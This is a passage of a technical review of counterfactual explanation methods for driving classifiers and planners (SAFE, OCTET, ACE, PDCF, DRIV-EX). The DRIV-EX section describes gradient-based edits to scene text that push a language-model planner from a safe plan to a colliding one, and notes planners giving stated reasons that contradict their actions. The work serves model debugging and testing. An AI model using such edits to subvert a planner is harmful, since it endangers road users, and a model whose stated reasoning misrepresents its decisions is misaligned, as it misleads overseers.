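An engineer who restricts the search to one object may miss a smaller change elsewhere. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, raise this objection to both STEEX and OCTET, although both can also search without a chosen target. Their own method uses a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each part of an image influenced the classifier's output. A generator receives the photograph, the map and the desired output, and returns an altered image. During training, it pays a penalty of

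Σ |x − x′| · (1 − s)

where x and x′ are the original and altered pixel values and s is the saliency of each pixel. Changes cost most where the map shows the least influence.

SAFE changed the classifier's output 93.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for a generator of the same type without the map. The paper gives 97.3% for STEEX and 96.1% for OCTET, but SAFE's images had a much better FID, 28 compared with 61 and 55. These comparisons are rough because the figures for STEEX and OCTET come from their own papers, and SAFE used images with a quarter as many pixels and explained a different network.

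In one example, SAFE changed the classifier's decision from "stop" to "go" by fading out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turning a street sign into a green traffic light. Perhaps one of these changes would have been enough. The generator learns a general way of editing scenes and doesn't search for the smallest change to each photograph, so it can change more than is necessary. If the saliency map misses something that influences the classifier, the penalty discourages the generator from changing it. Zemni and colleagues cite research in which saliency maps merely detected edges, regardless of the model they were supposed to explain.

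SAFE, STEEX and OCTET all need gradients from the classifier. TIME, a black-box method, does not, but it did worse on a similar classifier, succeeding 81.8% of the time and altering most of each image. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which describes TIME, concludes that complex scenes need specially designed methods.

### Whether the images help people

A high success rate and realistic images don't show that counterfactuals help people understand the model better. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers rarely check the usual metrics against human judgement. Zemni's team tested understanding directly by checking whether people who had seen counterfactuals could predict what the model would do next.

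The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a car could go right and deliberately gave it a flaw: cars on the left could also affect its answer. They then recruited 40 volunteers who were familiar with deep learning and assigned them at random to two groups of 20. The study took place online in two phases:

1. Each participant saw 16 photographs with the classifier's decision on each. One group also saw an OCTET counterfactual for every photograph.
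2. Each participant saw 12 new photographs, without decisions or counterfactuals, and guessed what the classifier would decide.

In both phases, the classifier was wrong about half the photographs, with equal numbers of each type of error. A participant who always gave the correct driving answer would therefore have scored 50%. Each form had five versions with different photographs, so the result didn't depend on one selection.

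| Group | Correct predictions of the classifier's output (%) | Participants who mentioned the left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With counterfactuals | 70 | 65 |
| Without counterfactuals | 52.5 | 0 |

The difference in predictions was about two more correct answers out of 12 (t-test, p = 0.0028). The group without counterfactuals did barely better than chance, even after seeing 16 of the classifier's decisions.

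The second column comes from written answers at the end, where participants explained their guess for one more photograph and described any particular or unexpected behaviour they had noticed. The researchers counted everyone who used the word "left", which was 13 people in one group and nobody in the other. One of the 13 asked whether the developers had mirrored training images without changing the labels, which could produce this kind of flaw.

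Counting uses of the word "left" is a crude test. Another of the 13 listed the position of vehicles "on the right or on the left" as an influence but named a different problem with the model. Still, a few loose matches can't explain a gap of 13 to zero. The seven people who never mentioned the left had seen the same kind of evidence and missed the flaw. Zemni and colleagues conclude that automated tests of whether an explanation contains a bias can't establish that people will find it.

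This is good evidence that the counterfactuals helped, but the conditions were favourable. The groups were small, and the volunteers knew more about neural networks than most drivers do. The classifier had only one planted flaw, and it concerned the presence of cars, which OCTET can easily add, move and remove. A flaw involving a faint texture might have gone unnoticed. Half of the classifier's decisions were wrong, which made its odd behaviour easier to spot than in a model that seldom fails. The other group received no explanation, so the study doesn't show that counterfactuals work better than other explanations, such as saliency maps.

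The classifier also only predicts whether an action is possible in a single photograph. It doesn't drive the car, so its output doesn't affect what happens next. One participant was unsure whether "turn right" meant turning a corner or moving into the next lane.

A person looking at counterfactuals also has to work out which differences matter. In *Explaining vision-based driving models*, a 2025 talk about the same flawed classifier, Zablocki showed a counterfactual in which parked cars had appeared on both sides of the road, the buildings were closer, the sky was darker and the car's own dashboard was brighter. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up method that uses a vision-language model to list such differences across many pairs of images and a language model to propose general rules, such as "dense traffic in the left lane". An image editor then adds or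 removes the proposed cause in other photographs to measure its effect on the classifier. Zablocki reported that this revealed the planted flaw 100% of the time, but the slides don't include the number of trials.

### When the model acts over time

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, review the few counterfactual methods then available for agents that make a series of decisions, and argue that they copy the single-image approach too closely. Those methods change what the agent observes at one moment until it picks a different action, but the reason for an action may lie in an earlier event or a later goal. People may also want to ask about something larger than one action. A passenger is more likely to wonder why the car took a particular route than why the steering angle changed slightly.

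The review therefore allows a counterfactual to change more than the observed scene. It could also change the agent's goal, the priority the agent gives to competing objectives, an outside event, or a social expectation, and the result could be a different action, plan or whole policy. For example, a self-driving taxi might take a longer route because it is collecting a second passenger, and would have taken the shorter one if its only goal had been to deliver the first. If the goal isn't visible to the camera, no edited street scene can express this explanation.

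The argument is weaker for some policies than for others. NVIDIA's steering network has no memory and no stated goal, so the current image completely determines its output. A changed frame can fully explain one of its steering angles, but not how the car got into that position. If a car hits a van because it braked two seconds late, a counterfactual for the final frame might show only that the van was too close.

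Time also makes it harder to construct a plausible counterfactual. Many agents look at several recent frames together to judge speed. If a search moves a car in one frame but not in the others, the car seems to jump. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, avoid editing the frames directly. Their method, PDCF, has four steps:

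1. Train an agent, the teacher, to drive in a simple simulator from four consecutive overhead images.
2. Train a much smaller network, the student, to imitate the teacher's choices from a list of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. This reduces the input from 32,768 pixel values to 24 numbers.
3. Use Wachter's method to find the smallest change to the list that makes the student choose the desired action.
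4. Turn the changed list back into images and check that the teacher chooses that action too.

In one motorway scene, the agent chose to go faster, but when the search moved the vehicle ahead closer, the agent changed to the left lane instead. An earlier generative method by Huber's team placed a vehicle off the road in the same scene. The table shows how often each method produced the desired action for three agents, named after the algorithms that trained them. A method by Olson's team did not work at all on the roundabout.

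| Agent | Motorway: Olson (%) | Motorway: Huber (%) | Motorway: PDCF (%) | Roundabout: Huber (%) | Roundabout: PDCF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 88.4 | 78.1 | 97.4 | 28.1 | 68.0 |
| DQN | 99.8 | 73.9 | 87.4 | 81.7 | 60.6 |
| PPO | 80.6 | 75.2 | 97.4 | 73.1 | 86.8 |

PDCF's changes were far easier to read, though it wasn't always the most successful method. On the motorway, it altered less than 2% of the pixels. Olson's method, which succeeded 99.8% of the time with the DQN agent, altered 99% of them, so a viewer could hardly tell which change had mattered. PDCF's success depended heavily on λ, which in this version multiplies the error in the output. Lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.1 kept the scenes closer to the originals but cut the success rate for the PPO agent on the motorway from 97.4% to 22.3%.

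The student is only a substitute, so the last step confirms that the change works on the teacher. It doesn't show that the change is the smallest one for the teacher, or that changes with no effect on the student also have no effect on the teacher. Samadi's team also says the method guarantees plausible scenes, but the search only minimises the distance between two lists of numbers. Nothing in that formula keeps vehicles on the road or stops them from overlapping.

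PDCF handles several frames but explains only a single action. To explain a sequence, an engineer could change the scene once in a simulator, let the policy drive on from there and compare the two routes. If the car originally brakes, changes lane and misses its exit, but does none of these after a parked van is moved, the comparison would connect one cause to a series of actions. The engineer would also have to repeat the unchanged drive several times to rule out ordinary variation between runs as the cause.

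## Turning an attack into an explanation with a diffusion model

STEEX and OCTET make their changes understandable by searching among a generator's codes instead of among pixels. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduces ACE, which changes pixels directly. ACE runs an ordinary attack on the photograph but gives the classifier only a copy cleaned by a diffusion model. The cleaning removes faint patterns, so the attack has to make changes large enough to survive it, and people can usually see those.

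### How ACE works

The cleaning is done by a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. If x₀ is a clean image, its version at noise level t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise

As t rises, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0, and noise gradually replaces the image. To create a new image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and works all the way back to a clean image. ACE adds only a little noise to an existing image, using 5 steps out of 100 for street scenes. The model that the researchers trained on 10,000 street images covered only the first quarter of the noise levels, so it couldn't have generated a scene from pure noise.

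The method has six steps:

1. Add a little noise to the current image.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model. The result looks much like the original but lacks fine patterns that the model can't tell from noise.
3. Give this cleaned image to the classifier and compute how far its output is from the desired one. Add a penalty for distance from the original photograph.
4. Compute the gradient back through the classifier and every denoising step, and use projected gradient descent to change the pixels. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for 50 rounds and keep the last cleaned image.
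5. Compare that image with the original and mark the regions that differ most, with a margin around them.
6. Add noise to the image and denoise it once more. At each denoising step, replace everything outside the marked regions with the original photograph at the same noise level.

The first four steps minimise

L(f(F(x′)), y) + λ · d(x, x′)

where F is the filter, f the classifier, y the desired output and d either L1 or L2 distance. This is the objective that attacks and explanations share, with a filter inserted before the classifier. The attack has no fixed budget, so only the penalty keeps the change small.

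The last two steps undo side effects of the denoiser, which redraws small details across the whole image. In a portrait, it might alter the person's hair even though the classifier only detects smiles.

### Results on a driving classifier

Jeanneret's team tested ACE on the street-scene classifier from the STEEX study, whose two answers they call "forward" and "slow down". They compared it with STEEX and with DiME, their own earlier method, which uses the classifier's gradient to steer a diffusion model while it redraws the image. They used five metrics:

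- The flip rate is the share of final images that the classifier assigns to the desired class.
- FID, the measure of realism reported for STEEX, favours methods that leave most pixels alone, because it compares altered photographs with a set that includes their originals.
- sFID corrects for this. The researchers split the photographs into two halves, altered one half and compared it with the other, then averaged the results of ten such splits.
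- S³ compares the original and altered images through a network that has learned to describe images without labels. A value of 1 means that the two descriptions match.
- COUT tests whether the changed pixels matter to the classifier. It copies them into the original photograph in stages, starting with the largest changes, and averages the probability of the desired class minus that of the original class. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the first few changes were enough.

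Lower is better for FID and sFID, and higher is better for the rest.

| Method | Flip rate (%) | FID | sFID | S³ | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 99.5 | 58.8 | – | – | – |
| DiME | 90.5 | 7.94 | 11.40 | 0.946 | 0.244 |
| ACE with L1 distance | 99.9 | 1.02 | 6.25 | 0.997 | 0.745 |
| ACE with L2 distance | 99.9 | 1.56 | 6.53 | 0.995 | 0.788 |

ACE did best on every metric, but its lead in FID exaggerates the difference in realism because ACE copies most of the scene from the photograph, while STEEX redraws all of it. On a second set of street scenes, BDD-OIA, DiME's FID was more than six times that of ACE with L1 distance (13.70 against 2.09), but ACE's sFID was only 15% lower (22.13 against 26.06).

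The changes were so small that the researchers had to enlarge parts of the images to show them. In their examples, ACE altered the prediction by adding traffic-light colours to buildings. STEEX had produced red and green gleams on façades for the same classifier. The two methods use different generators and searches, so their agreement makes it more likely that this weakness belongs to the classifier and not to either method, although the evidence is still only a handful of selected pictures.

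None of the five metrics measures faithfulness. A method could score well on all of them by always finding a minor influence on the classifier and missing a major one.

### What the filter can hide

ACE searches for a change that works on the classifier and the filter together, but the explanation is supposed to be about the classifier alone. An undefended classifier may rely on non-robust features, and the filter removes the fine patterns that carry many of them. The attack then has to change other features, so its result can look sensible without revealing the classifier's worst weakness.

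In the brake-light example, suppose a filter erases any faint pattern in the background but leaves the lamp unchanged. Changes to the scenery no longer affect the score, so an attack through the filter has to darken the lamp. Darkening each of the lamp's 40 pixels by 0.375 is then a smallest change under L∞, L2 and L1, so the scenery never appears in any explanation even though it carries most of the weight.

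The denoiser removes the L∞ pattern by replacing the background with a typical one. Adding noise alone wouldn't be enough, because random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel would typically move this policy's score by only about 0.02, while the pattern would still lower it by 0.3.

ACE's supporters can reply that people can use only changes they can see, and that a faint pattern gives them "no real feedback", as Jeanneret and colleagues put it. They can also reply that the final image still changes the classifier's output. The paper doesn't state outright that the flip rate is computed with the filter off, but that is the natural reading, since the filter is used only in the search. In the brake-light example, darkening the lamp stops the car from braking with or without the filter.

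These replies establish that the explanation is true, but it may be incomplete. An engineer deciding whether the policy is safe could run the same attack with and without the filter and compare the distances. For the brake-light policy, the smallest L∞ change is 0.375 with the filter and 0.0097 without it. A gap that large would be a clear sign that the readable explanation leaves something out.

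ACE's changes can also depend on the particular filter used to make them. To save computation, ACE uses a shortened series of denoising steps during the attack. When the researchers instead finished face images with the full series, and didn't restore the unchanged regions, the flip rate fell from almost 100% to about 93%.

### Ruling out implausible changes

Several later methods restrict the search further, to keep strange or irrelevant changes out of the explanation. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) restricts it to one region, chosen from a saliency map for the classifier's original answer. The attack then changes the compressed version of the image that a latent diffusion model works on, with the gradient set to zero outside that region. Because the attack can no longer rely on small changes spread across the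 whole image, it needs more rounds and makes larger changes to the object itself.

On three pairs of animal classes, with the same type of network, this method had flip rates of 98.5% to 100%, compared with 47% to 97% for ACE. Luu's team designed it partly in response to DVCE, which corrects the classifier's gradient with that of a second, robustly trained classifier. They argue that viewers may credit the first classifier with knowledge that comes from the second.

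That is a good objection, but it also applies to their own method. Their diffusion model receives the name of the desired class as text while it removes noise. It may therefore add the long fur of a Persian cat because the text names that breed, whether or not the classifier relies on fur. To check what the classifier relied on, Luu and colleagues made saliency maps for several of the altered images, and these highlighted the new details. This is weak evidence, since they had already used a map from the same algorithm to choose where the image could change. They report no faithfulness score.

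In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further and discourage changes to spurious factors, which are features that accompany the correct answer without causing it. For example, they treat a traffic sign's shape as spurious and its content as causal. Their method, CECAS, uses a second network to split the classifier's internal features into causal and spurious ones. It then runs an attack like ACE's with an added term, α · L_S, that penalises changes to the spurious part.

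The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may rely on such factors, but they consider changes to them uninformative. Their own results suggest that these changes are informative. As they raised α for a smile classifier, the flip rate kept falling, and they conclude that many of the earlier successes had come from "spurious shortcuts". The classifier was therefore using those shortcuts, and CECAS stopped showing them. The researchers describe the remaining counterfactuals as more faithful to causal semantics, meaning how the world works, but an engineer looking for faults needs an explanation that is faithful to the model.

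When ACE changed faces from "young" to "old", it put dark patches on some women's chins. Qiao and colleagues regard the patches as an artefact of the link between beards and age in photographs of men, and CECAS avoids them. But if a dark chin makes the classifier more likely to predict "old", the patches are the most useful part of the explanation. Adding only the patches to other photographs would show whether the classifier responds to them.

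Qiao's team measured realism, closeness and flip rate, and had GPT-4o rate the images, but they didn't score faithfulness. On BDD-OIA street scenes, ACE did better on five of their six numerical metrics, all except COUT. GPT-4o also rated ACE slightly higher, 7.86 out of 10 against 7.77, though the prompt it was given wrongly described the street scenes as "animal images".

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents C-VCE, a method that builds a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", into the diffusion model. A user switches one concept on or off, and the model redraws the relevant part of the face. When used to add smiles, C-VCE changed a separate classifier's output 97.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE, but it kept the images closer to the originals.

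The team then tried to add beards to women's faces with both methods, a combination that is rare in the training photographs. The DVCE version changed the classifier's output 74.8% of the time and C-VCE only 1.3%, because C-VCE mostly left the faces as they were. Oueslati and colleagues treat this as a strength of C-VCE, since the DVCE version's images looked unnatural. But they don't measure faithfulness, and C-VCE's result is misleading as an explanation of the classifier. Someone who saw only C-VCE's images might conclude that the classifier never detects a beard on a woman, although it often did in the DVCE version's images.

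A street-scene generator with the same tendency would be unlikely to put a green gleam on a wall, since few recorded walls have one. It would then miss the weakness that STEEX and ACE both found.

### Attempts to measure faithfulness

An explanation also needs a description of what changed, and for hundreds of images a person can't easily write one by hand. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, automate this step. Their search resembles STEEX's but has no distance penalty. Starting from the photograph's code z, it repeats

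z ← z + η · ∇f(G(z))

where G is the generator, f the classifier's score and η the step size, until the score reaches the target. A set of smaller models, one for each attribute, then estimates how much the image's age, glasses, smile and so on have changed. The importance of attribute a is

φₐ = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / range of a

where gₐ is the model that predicts it. Averaging these scores over many images summarises what the counterfactuals tend to change.

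The scores measure how two images differ, not what caused the classifier to respond. If the generator always adds glasses when it makes a face look older, glasses will get a high score even if the classifier ignores them. The scores also cover only the attributes on the list, so coloured light on buildings would get no score if the list had no attribute for it.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, tie the explanation more closely to the classifier. They criticise methods that depend on a separate encoder and generator for neglecting the classifier's own features and decision boundaries. The last layer of a typical classifier is linear, so in the space of its final features z, the boundary between two classes is flat. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary as a mirror and moves straight through it:

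zₖ = z − 2k · (w·z + b) / ‖w‖² · w

Here w and b are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases. At k = 0.5 the point lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the starting point's reflection across the boundary, where the classifier's confidences in the two classes are swapped. (The formula printed in the paper omits one factor of ‖w‖.) The move to the boundary is the same as DeepFool's step, but in feature space instead of pixel space. A trained decoder then turns each point into an image, showing how the picture changes as k rises.

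Mirror-CFE sets the features and confidence in advance, so the researchers can check whether the finished image produces them. On images of digits, clothing and blood cells, the achieved confidence differed from the target by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points on average. The researchers report this faithfulness score only for Mirror-CFE, since the other methods don't set such a target.

The score shows that the image reaches Mirror-CFE's target, but an invisible perturbation could reach it too. When Chowdhury and colleagues used an ordinary distance penalty in training, the decoder learned to add imperceptible noise that changed the output. They replaced the penalty with one that keeps distances between images proportional to distances between features. Even so, they describe the first image past the boundary as adversarial in the blood-cell example and in two of the three clothing examples.

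They also tested for adversarial changes by blurring each image slightly and classifying it again, which should undo the effect of fine noise but not of a visible change. On digits, blurring reduced the success rate of projected gradient descent from 100% to 74%, but reduced the rate for Mirror-CFE's first images past the boundary only from 100% to 99%. On blood cells, however, projected gradient descent kept its 99% success rate. Mirror-CFE's first images for clothing and blood cells also had a 99% success rate after blurring, even though the researchers considered most of their own examples adversarial. Passing the blur test is therefore poor evidence that a change is meaningful.

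The most thorough attempt is by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They argue that a counterfactual that reveals the features a model uses is worth more than a better-looking one that doesn't. In their view, keeping to realistic images isn't enough, because a realistic change may still exploit a small local irregularity in the classifier that has little to do with how it behaves in general.

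The SCE method trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion filter until the original classifier changes its prediction. A second explanation for the same image cannot reuse the changes made in the first.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers train another copy of the classifier from different random starting weights and count how many successful changes also work on it. They also test usefulness by planting flaws, such as a dataset in which photographs of smiling people tended to have a copyright tag in the corner. A simulated user who knows the truth looks at the counterfactuals and corrects the training data, and the researchers retrain the classifier. The "errors removed" columns give the share of the classifier's mistakes that this process eliminated on test images without the planted link.

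| Task | Flip rate: ACE (%) | Flip rate: SCE (%) | Also works on copy: ACE (%) | Also works on copy: SCE (%) | Errors removed: ACE (%) | Errors removed: SCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99.0 | 81.0 | 98.0 | 92.6 | – | – |
| Blond hair | 51.0 | 91.0 | 80.4 | 97.8 | – | – |
| Smiling, with tag (ResNet-18) | 34.0 | 94.0 | 55.9 | 100 | 37.8 | 69.6 |
| Smiling, with tag (vision transformer) | 59.0 | 66.5 | 54.6 | 63.9 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
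| Brightness of a square | 3.4 | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 0 | 93.4 |
| Tumour tissue | 56.5 | 53.0 | 29.2 | 100 | 7.0 | 22.0 |

The paper states that SCE scored highest on the copy test in five of the six tasks, but in its table ACE scored higher in two. One of these is a perfect score on squares, which means little because ACE changed the classifier's answer for only 3.4% of the images.

The copy test favours SCE, which already searches on a copy of the classifier. It also measures something slightly different from faithfulness, because a change that fails on the copy may exploit a flaw in the original weights, which a car would drive with. The repair test is more convincing because it measures whether the explanations helped a user fix a known fault. SCE did better wherever the team ran this test, though the user was simulated and none of the tasks involved driving.

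ACE fails most clearly on the squares. The classifier was supposed to judge a small square's brightness but had learned to use the plainly visible background instead, yet ACE almost never found a change that worked. The diffusion filter probably wasn't the cause. SCE uses one too, and when Bender and colleagues removed it, the flip rate fell from 100% to 48.5% and the share of changes that also worked on the copy fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. Removing the smoothing left a flip rate of only 2%. A search can therefore miss an obvious weakness because the classifier's gradient gives it no useful direction.

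### Predicting a new mistake

All these scores measure images that the method itself produced. Another test is whether the explanations help someone predict something new about the model. Someone reads the explanations, guesses what the model responds to, and finds or makes a natural image that should fool the model if the guess is right. The test supports the explanations if the model makes the predicted mistake. No filter or generator alters the new image, so their artefacts can't cause the mistake.

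Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE's explanations of two face classifiers. Many of ACE's changes from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed one person with and without a frown against the same background. The frown changed the prediction from young to old. To change a prediction to "smiling", ACE tended to raise the cheekbones and redden the cheeks. The classifier labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence.

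A frown doesn't make anyone older, so the second photograph is an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense if the change counts as small enough. The person actually frowned and the image wasn't edited, so the explanation had identified a way to fool the classifier that worked in the real world.

The trials are very small, however. If the classifier was already unsure about the person's age, raised eyebrows or a turn of the head might have changed its answer too. Testing photographs of several people with several expressions would show whether frowning has more effect than other changes. The paper also doesn't compare people with high and low cheekbones who are otherwise alike.

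Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022) made this kind of test central to *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They altered the internal values of an image generator until it produced features that made an object classifier mistake one class for another. They studied the resulting images and guessed which ordinary object the classifier wrongly associated with the second class. To test the guess, they pasted a natural photograph of that object into photographs of the first class. In the cases they present, these copy-and-paste attacks caused the predicted mistake.

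The pasted object contains no optimised pixels, so a success can't be due to an invisible pattern from the attack. It could still be due to the pasting, which covers part of the scene and adds sharp edges. Pasting unrelated objects of the same size in the same place would control for that.

Jeanneret's team ran such a test only on faces, but the driving classifier is an obvious candidate too. If red light on a building makes the classifier predict "slow down", it should wrongly predict "slow down" more often for photographs of a clear road beside a red shop sign than for photographs of the same road with the sign switched off or lit in blue. GIFT uses an image editor to test proposed causes in a similar way, but photographs would also rule out side effects of the editing.

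This kind of test can confirm a weakness but can't show that there are no others. A person has to put a guess into words and find a natural scene that matches it. Nobody could do that with the faint background pattern that stops the brake-light policy from braking, so an explanation could pass every such test and still leave that pattern undiscovered.

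## Counterfactual explanations for a language-model planner

If a planner reads a written description of the traffic instead of camera images, a counterfactual can be a single changed number. In *DRIV-EX*, Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) searched for small edits to such descriptions that turned a language model's safe plan into a dangerous one. They also planted shortcuts in some planners' training data, so they knew what a good explanation of those planners should contain.

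### The planner and the test scenes

*LC-LLM* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to predict whether a vehicle on a motorway will change lanes in the next four seconds. The input gives the vehicle's speed, acceleration, type, size and recent positions, and the type, speed and distance of the vehicles around it. The model writes a few lines of reasoning, then a digit for the manoeuvre (0 for staying in lane, 1 for moving left, 2 for moving right), and then four future positions. The scenes come from the highD dataset (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018), which contains drone recordings of 110,000 vehicles on German motorways.

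Cardiel's team treats the prediction as a plan for the vehicle. They trained planners from three language models, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Among 24,000 validation scenes, they found 809 in which the human driver's path counted as a potential collision. They kept those in which the planner had chosen a different, safe manoeuvre: 75 scenes for Llama3, 49 for Mistral and 90 for Qwen2.5. They then searched for an edit that would make the planner choose the driver's manoeuvre, which was most often a move to the right.

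The 809 scenes were presumably not crashes. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the critical manoeuvres in their recordings mainly to tailgating and risky lane changes. Researchers also have to calculate whether an edited scene ends in a collision, because no recording shows what the other vehicles would have done.

### How DRIV-EX edits a scene

A gradient shows how to make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no slightly different word. Language models do, however, represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and those numbers can change gradually. The first stage of DRIV-EX uses them to find the direction of change:

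1. Start with the embeddings of the original description.
2. Round each embedding to the nearest real token, give the resulting text to the planner and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient at the rounded tokens, but use it to move the unrounded embeddings. Steps too small to reach another token then add up over several rounds.

The loss is

−log P(y* | x) + λ · (1 − average similarity of x to x₀)

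where y* is the digit for the desired manoeuvre, x is the edited text and x₀ is the original. This is the objective that attacks and explanations share, with λ on the distance.

The rounded text is often incoherent, so the second stage rewrites it. A copy of the language model that has learned to write scene descriptions, but not to plan, produces the description again from left to right. At each position it picks the token v with the highest value of

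fluency(v) − w · ‖v − e‖² − w′ · ‖v − o‖²

Here fluency(v) is the copy's score for v as the next token, e is the token from the first stage, and o is the original token. The distances are between embeddings, and the weights w and w′ include a factor that puts the distances on the same scale as the fluency scores. DRIV-EX repeats both stages for a set number of rounds. Among the rewritten texts that change the decision, it returns the one most similar to the original.

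The search targets only the manoeuvre digit, on the assumption that the trajectory will follow. The trajectory did follow in all of the Llama3 counterfactuals, 91.8% of the Mistral ones and 90.0% of the Qwen2.5 ones.

### Success rates

An edit counted as a success if it met three conditions:

- The planner's most likely digit was the desired one.
- Every edited item still fitted the template, so that vehicles were cars or trucks and numbers stayed within the range of the training data.
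- The edited text had a BERTScore of at least 0.95 with the original. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. Random pairs of scenes averaged 0.864 and scenes that differed in one item averaged 0.989, so the threshold leaves room for several changes.

DRIV-EX succeeded in 61.3% of scenes for Llama3 (46 scenes), 69.4% for Mistral (34) and 34.4% for Qwen2.5 (31). It did better than every method the team compared it with. On Llama3, PEZ, which takes similar gradient steps but doesn't rewrite the text, reached 45.3%. DAB, a method for steering what a language model writes, always produced the desired digit but strayed too far from the original scene. When the team held it closer to the original, it produced the digit only 46.7% of the time.

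The researchers chose the settings for every method on the same 75 Llama3 scenes they used to report results, so all the Llama3 results are probably better than they would be on new scenes. Most of the Mistral and Qwen2.5 scenes also come from that set.

Some edits change more than they need to. An optional last step tests which changes are necessary by restoring the original values in every possible combination. For Llama3, this raised the success rate from 61.3% to 65.3% and the share of edits that produced the desired digit from 64.0% to 66.7%. The second increase means that in two scenes, undoing part of an edit produced the manoeuvre that the full edit had not. The refined edits are therefore the better ones to use as explanations.

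### A worked example: two changed speeds

In one published example, the planner controls a 17-metre truck travelling at 91.37 km/h in the right-hand lane. Another truck is 27 metres ahead at 87.44 km/h, and a car is beside it in the next lane at 98.21 km/h. The planner keeps its lane, and its stated reasons are that the way ahead and the left side are blocked.

DRIV-EX raised the truck's speed to 97.37 km/h and lowered the car's to 93.21 km/h. The planner then moved left to overtake, on a path that leads to a collision after three seconds.

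The edit makes overtaking more attractive and more dangerous. The truck had been closing on the truck ahead at about 4 km/h and now closes at about 10 km/h. The car had been pulling away from the overtaking truck at about 7 km/h and now falls back at about 4 km/h. In three seconds it drops back only 3.5 metres, so it is still alongside when the truck moves over. The planner's reasoning still includes the statement that the left side is blocked.

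The edited description also contradicts itself. It gives the truck's speed as 97.37 km/h, but it also lists the truck's positions over the previous two seconds, which DRIV-EX didn't change. The last two positions are 10.18 metres and 0.4 seconds apart, which implies a speed of 91.6 km/h. The template check can't detect this because it examines each number separately.

### Planted shortcuts

It is hard to judge whether an explanation of an ordinary planner is correct, because nobody knows in advance what the planner relies on. Planting a shortcut in the training data solves this problem, provided the model learns it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by inserting special tokens that determined the label into some of a classifier's training texts. To check that the models had learned the shortcut, they tested them on texts in which only those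 tokens predicted the label. The models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original texts scored 50%, no better than chance. Some popular explanation methods still did poorly at identifying the tokens.

Cardiel's team trained two Llama3 planners on altered data. In one version, every vehicle that moved right was called a truck, whatever its size. In the other, whenever a vehicle moved right, the speeds of all surrounding vehicles ended in 3, 6 or 9. Both planners performed about as well as ordinary ones on scenes that followed the planted rule, but drove much less safely when the rule was absent or reversed. This is good evidence that they had learned the shortcuts, although they could still use other information.

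The table shows how often successful counterfactuals changed the tokens that carried the shortcut.

| Planted shortcut | Counterfactuals | Shortcut tokens changed (%) | Shortcut tokens changed in line with the rule (%) | Other tokens changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type | 19 | 89.5 | 84.2 | 8.0 |
| Last digit of speeds | 135 | 52.9 | 34.0 | 5.3 |

The digit result is more impressive, despite its lower percentages. The last decimal of another vehicle's speed has no bearing on whether to change lanes, and few engineers would think to check it. Each scene also has several such digits, and the search can change the decision without changing all of them. About 64% of the changed digits followed the planted rule. For a move to the right, random replacement would produce a 3, 6 or 9 only about a third of the time.

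The vehicle-type test gives less clear evidence, because an ordinary planner may already associate trucks with moving right. Trucks usually keep to the right-hand lane, and Peng and colleagues had marked being a truck as a notable feature of moving right in their training text. In one published counterfactual for this planner, a car became a truck and, for no obvious reason, also shrank from 5.05 to 4.05 metres.

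Both shortcuts are well suited to DRIV-EX because each depends on tokens that it can replace. It can't add or delete tokens, so it couldn't reveal a planner that relied on the number of vehicles listed. The researchers also knew where to look, and they didn't test whether other people would notice the shortcuts, whereas the OCTET study did run such a test with its planted flaw. Still, a tenfold difference in how often tokens change would stand out to someone who counted changes over many scenes. A single counterfactual is less dependable, since two of the 19 in the vehicle-type test didn't change the vehicle type.

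### Lateral velocity in the ordinary planner

The team then counted changes for the ordinary Llama3 planner, without looking for a particular shortcut. In 33 counterfactuals, the planner switched from keeping its lane to a move right that led to a collision. More than half of these changed the vehicle's lateral (sideways) velocity. In the 19 closest to the original text, the edits raised the vehicle's rightward speed from 0–0.43 km/h to 0.47–4.0 km/h.

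In one case, the only change was an increase in lateral velocity from 0.29 to 1.29 km/h. The planner moved to the right and collided. It gave overtaking as its reason, although it also wrote that the right side was blocked, and it didn't mention lateral velocity. *ReasonBreak* likewise found that a model's stated reasons poorly predicted what it would do.

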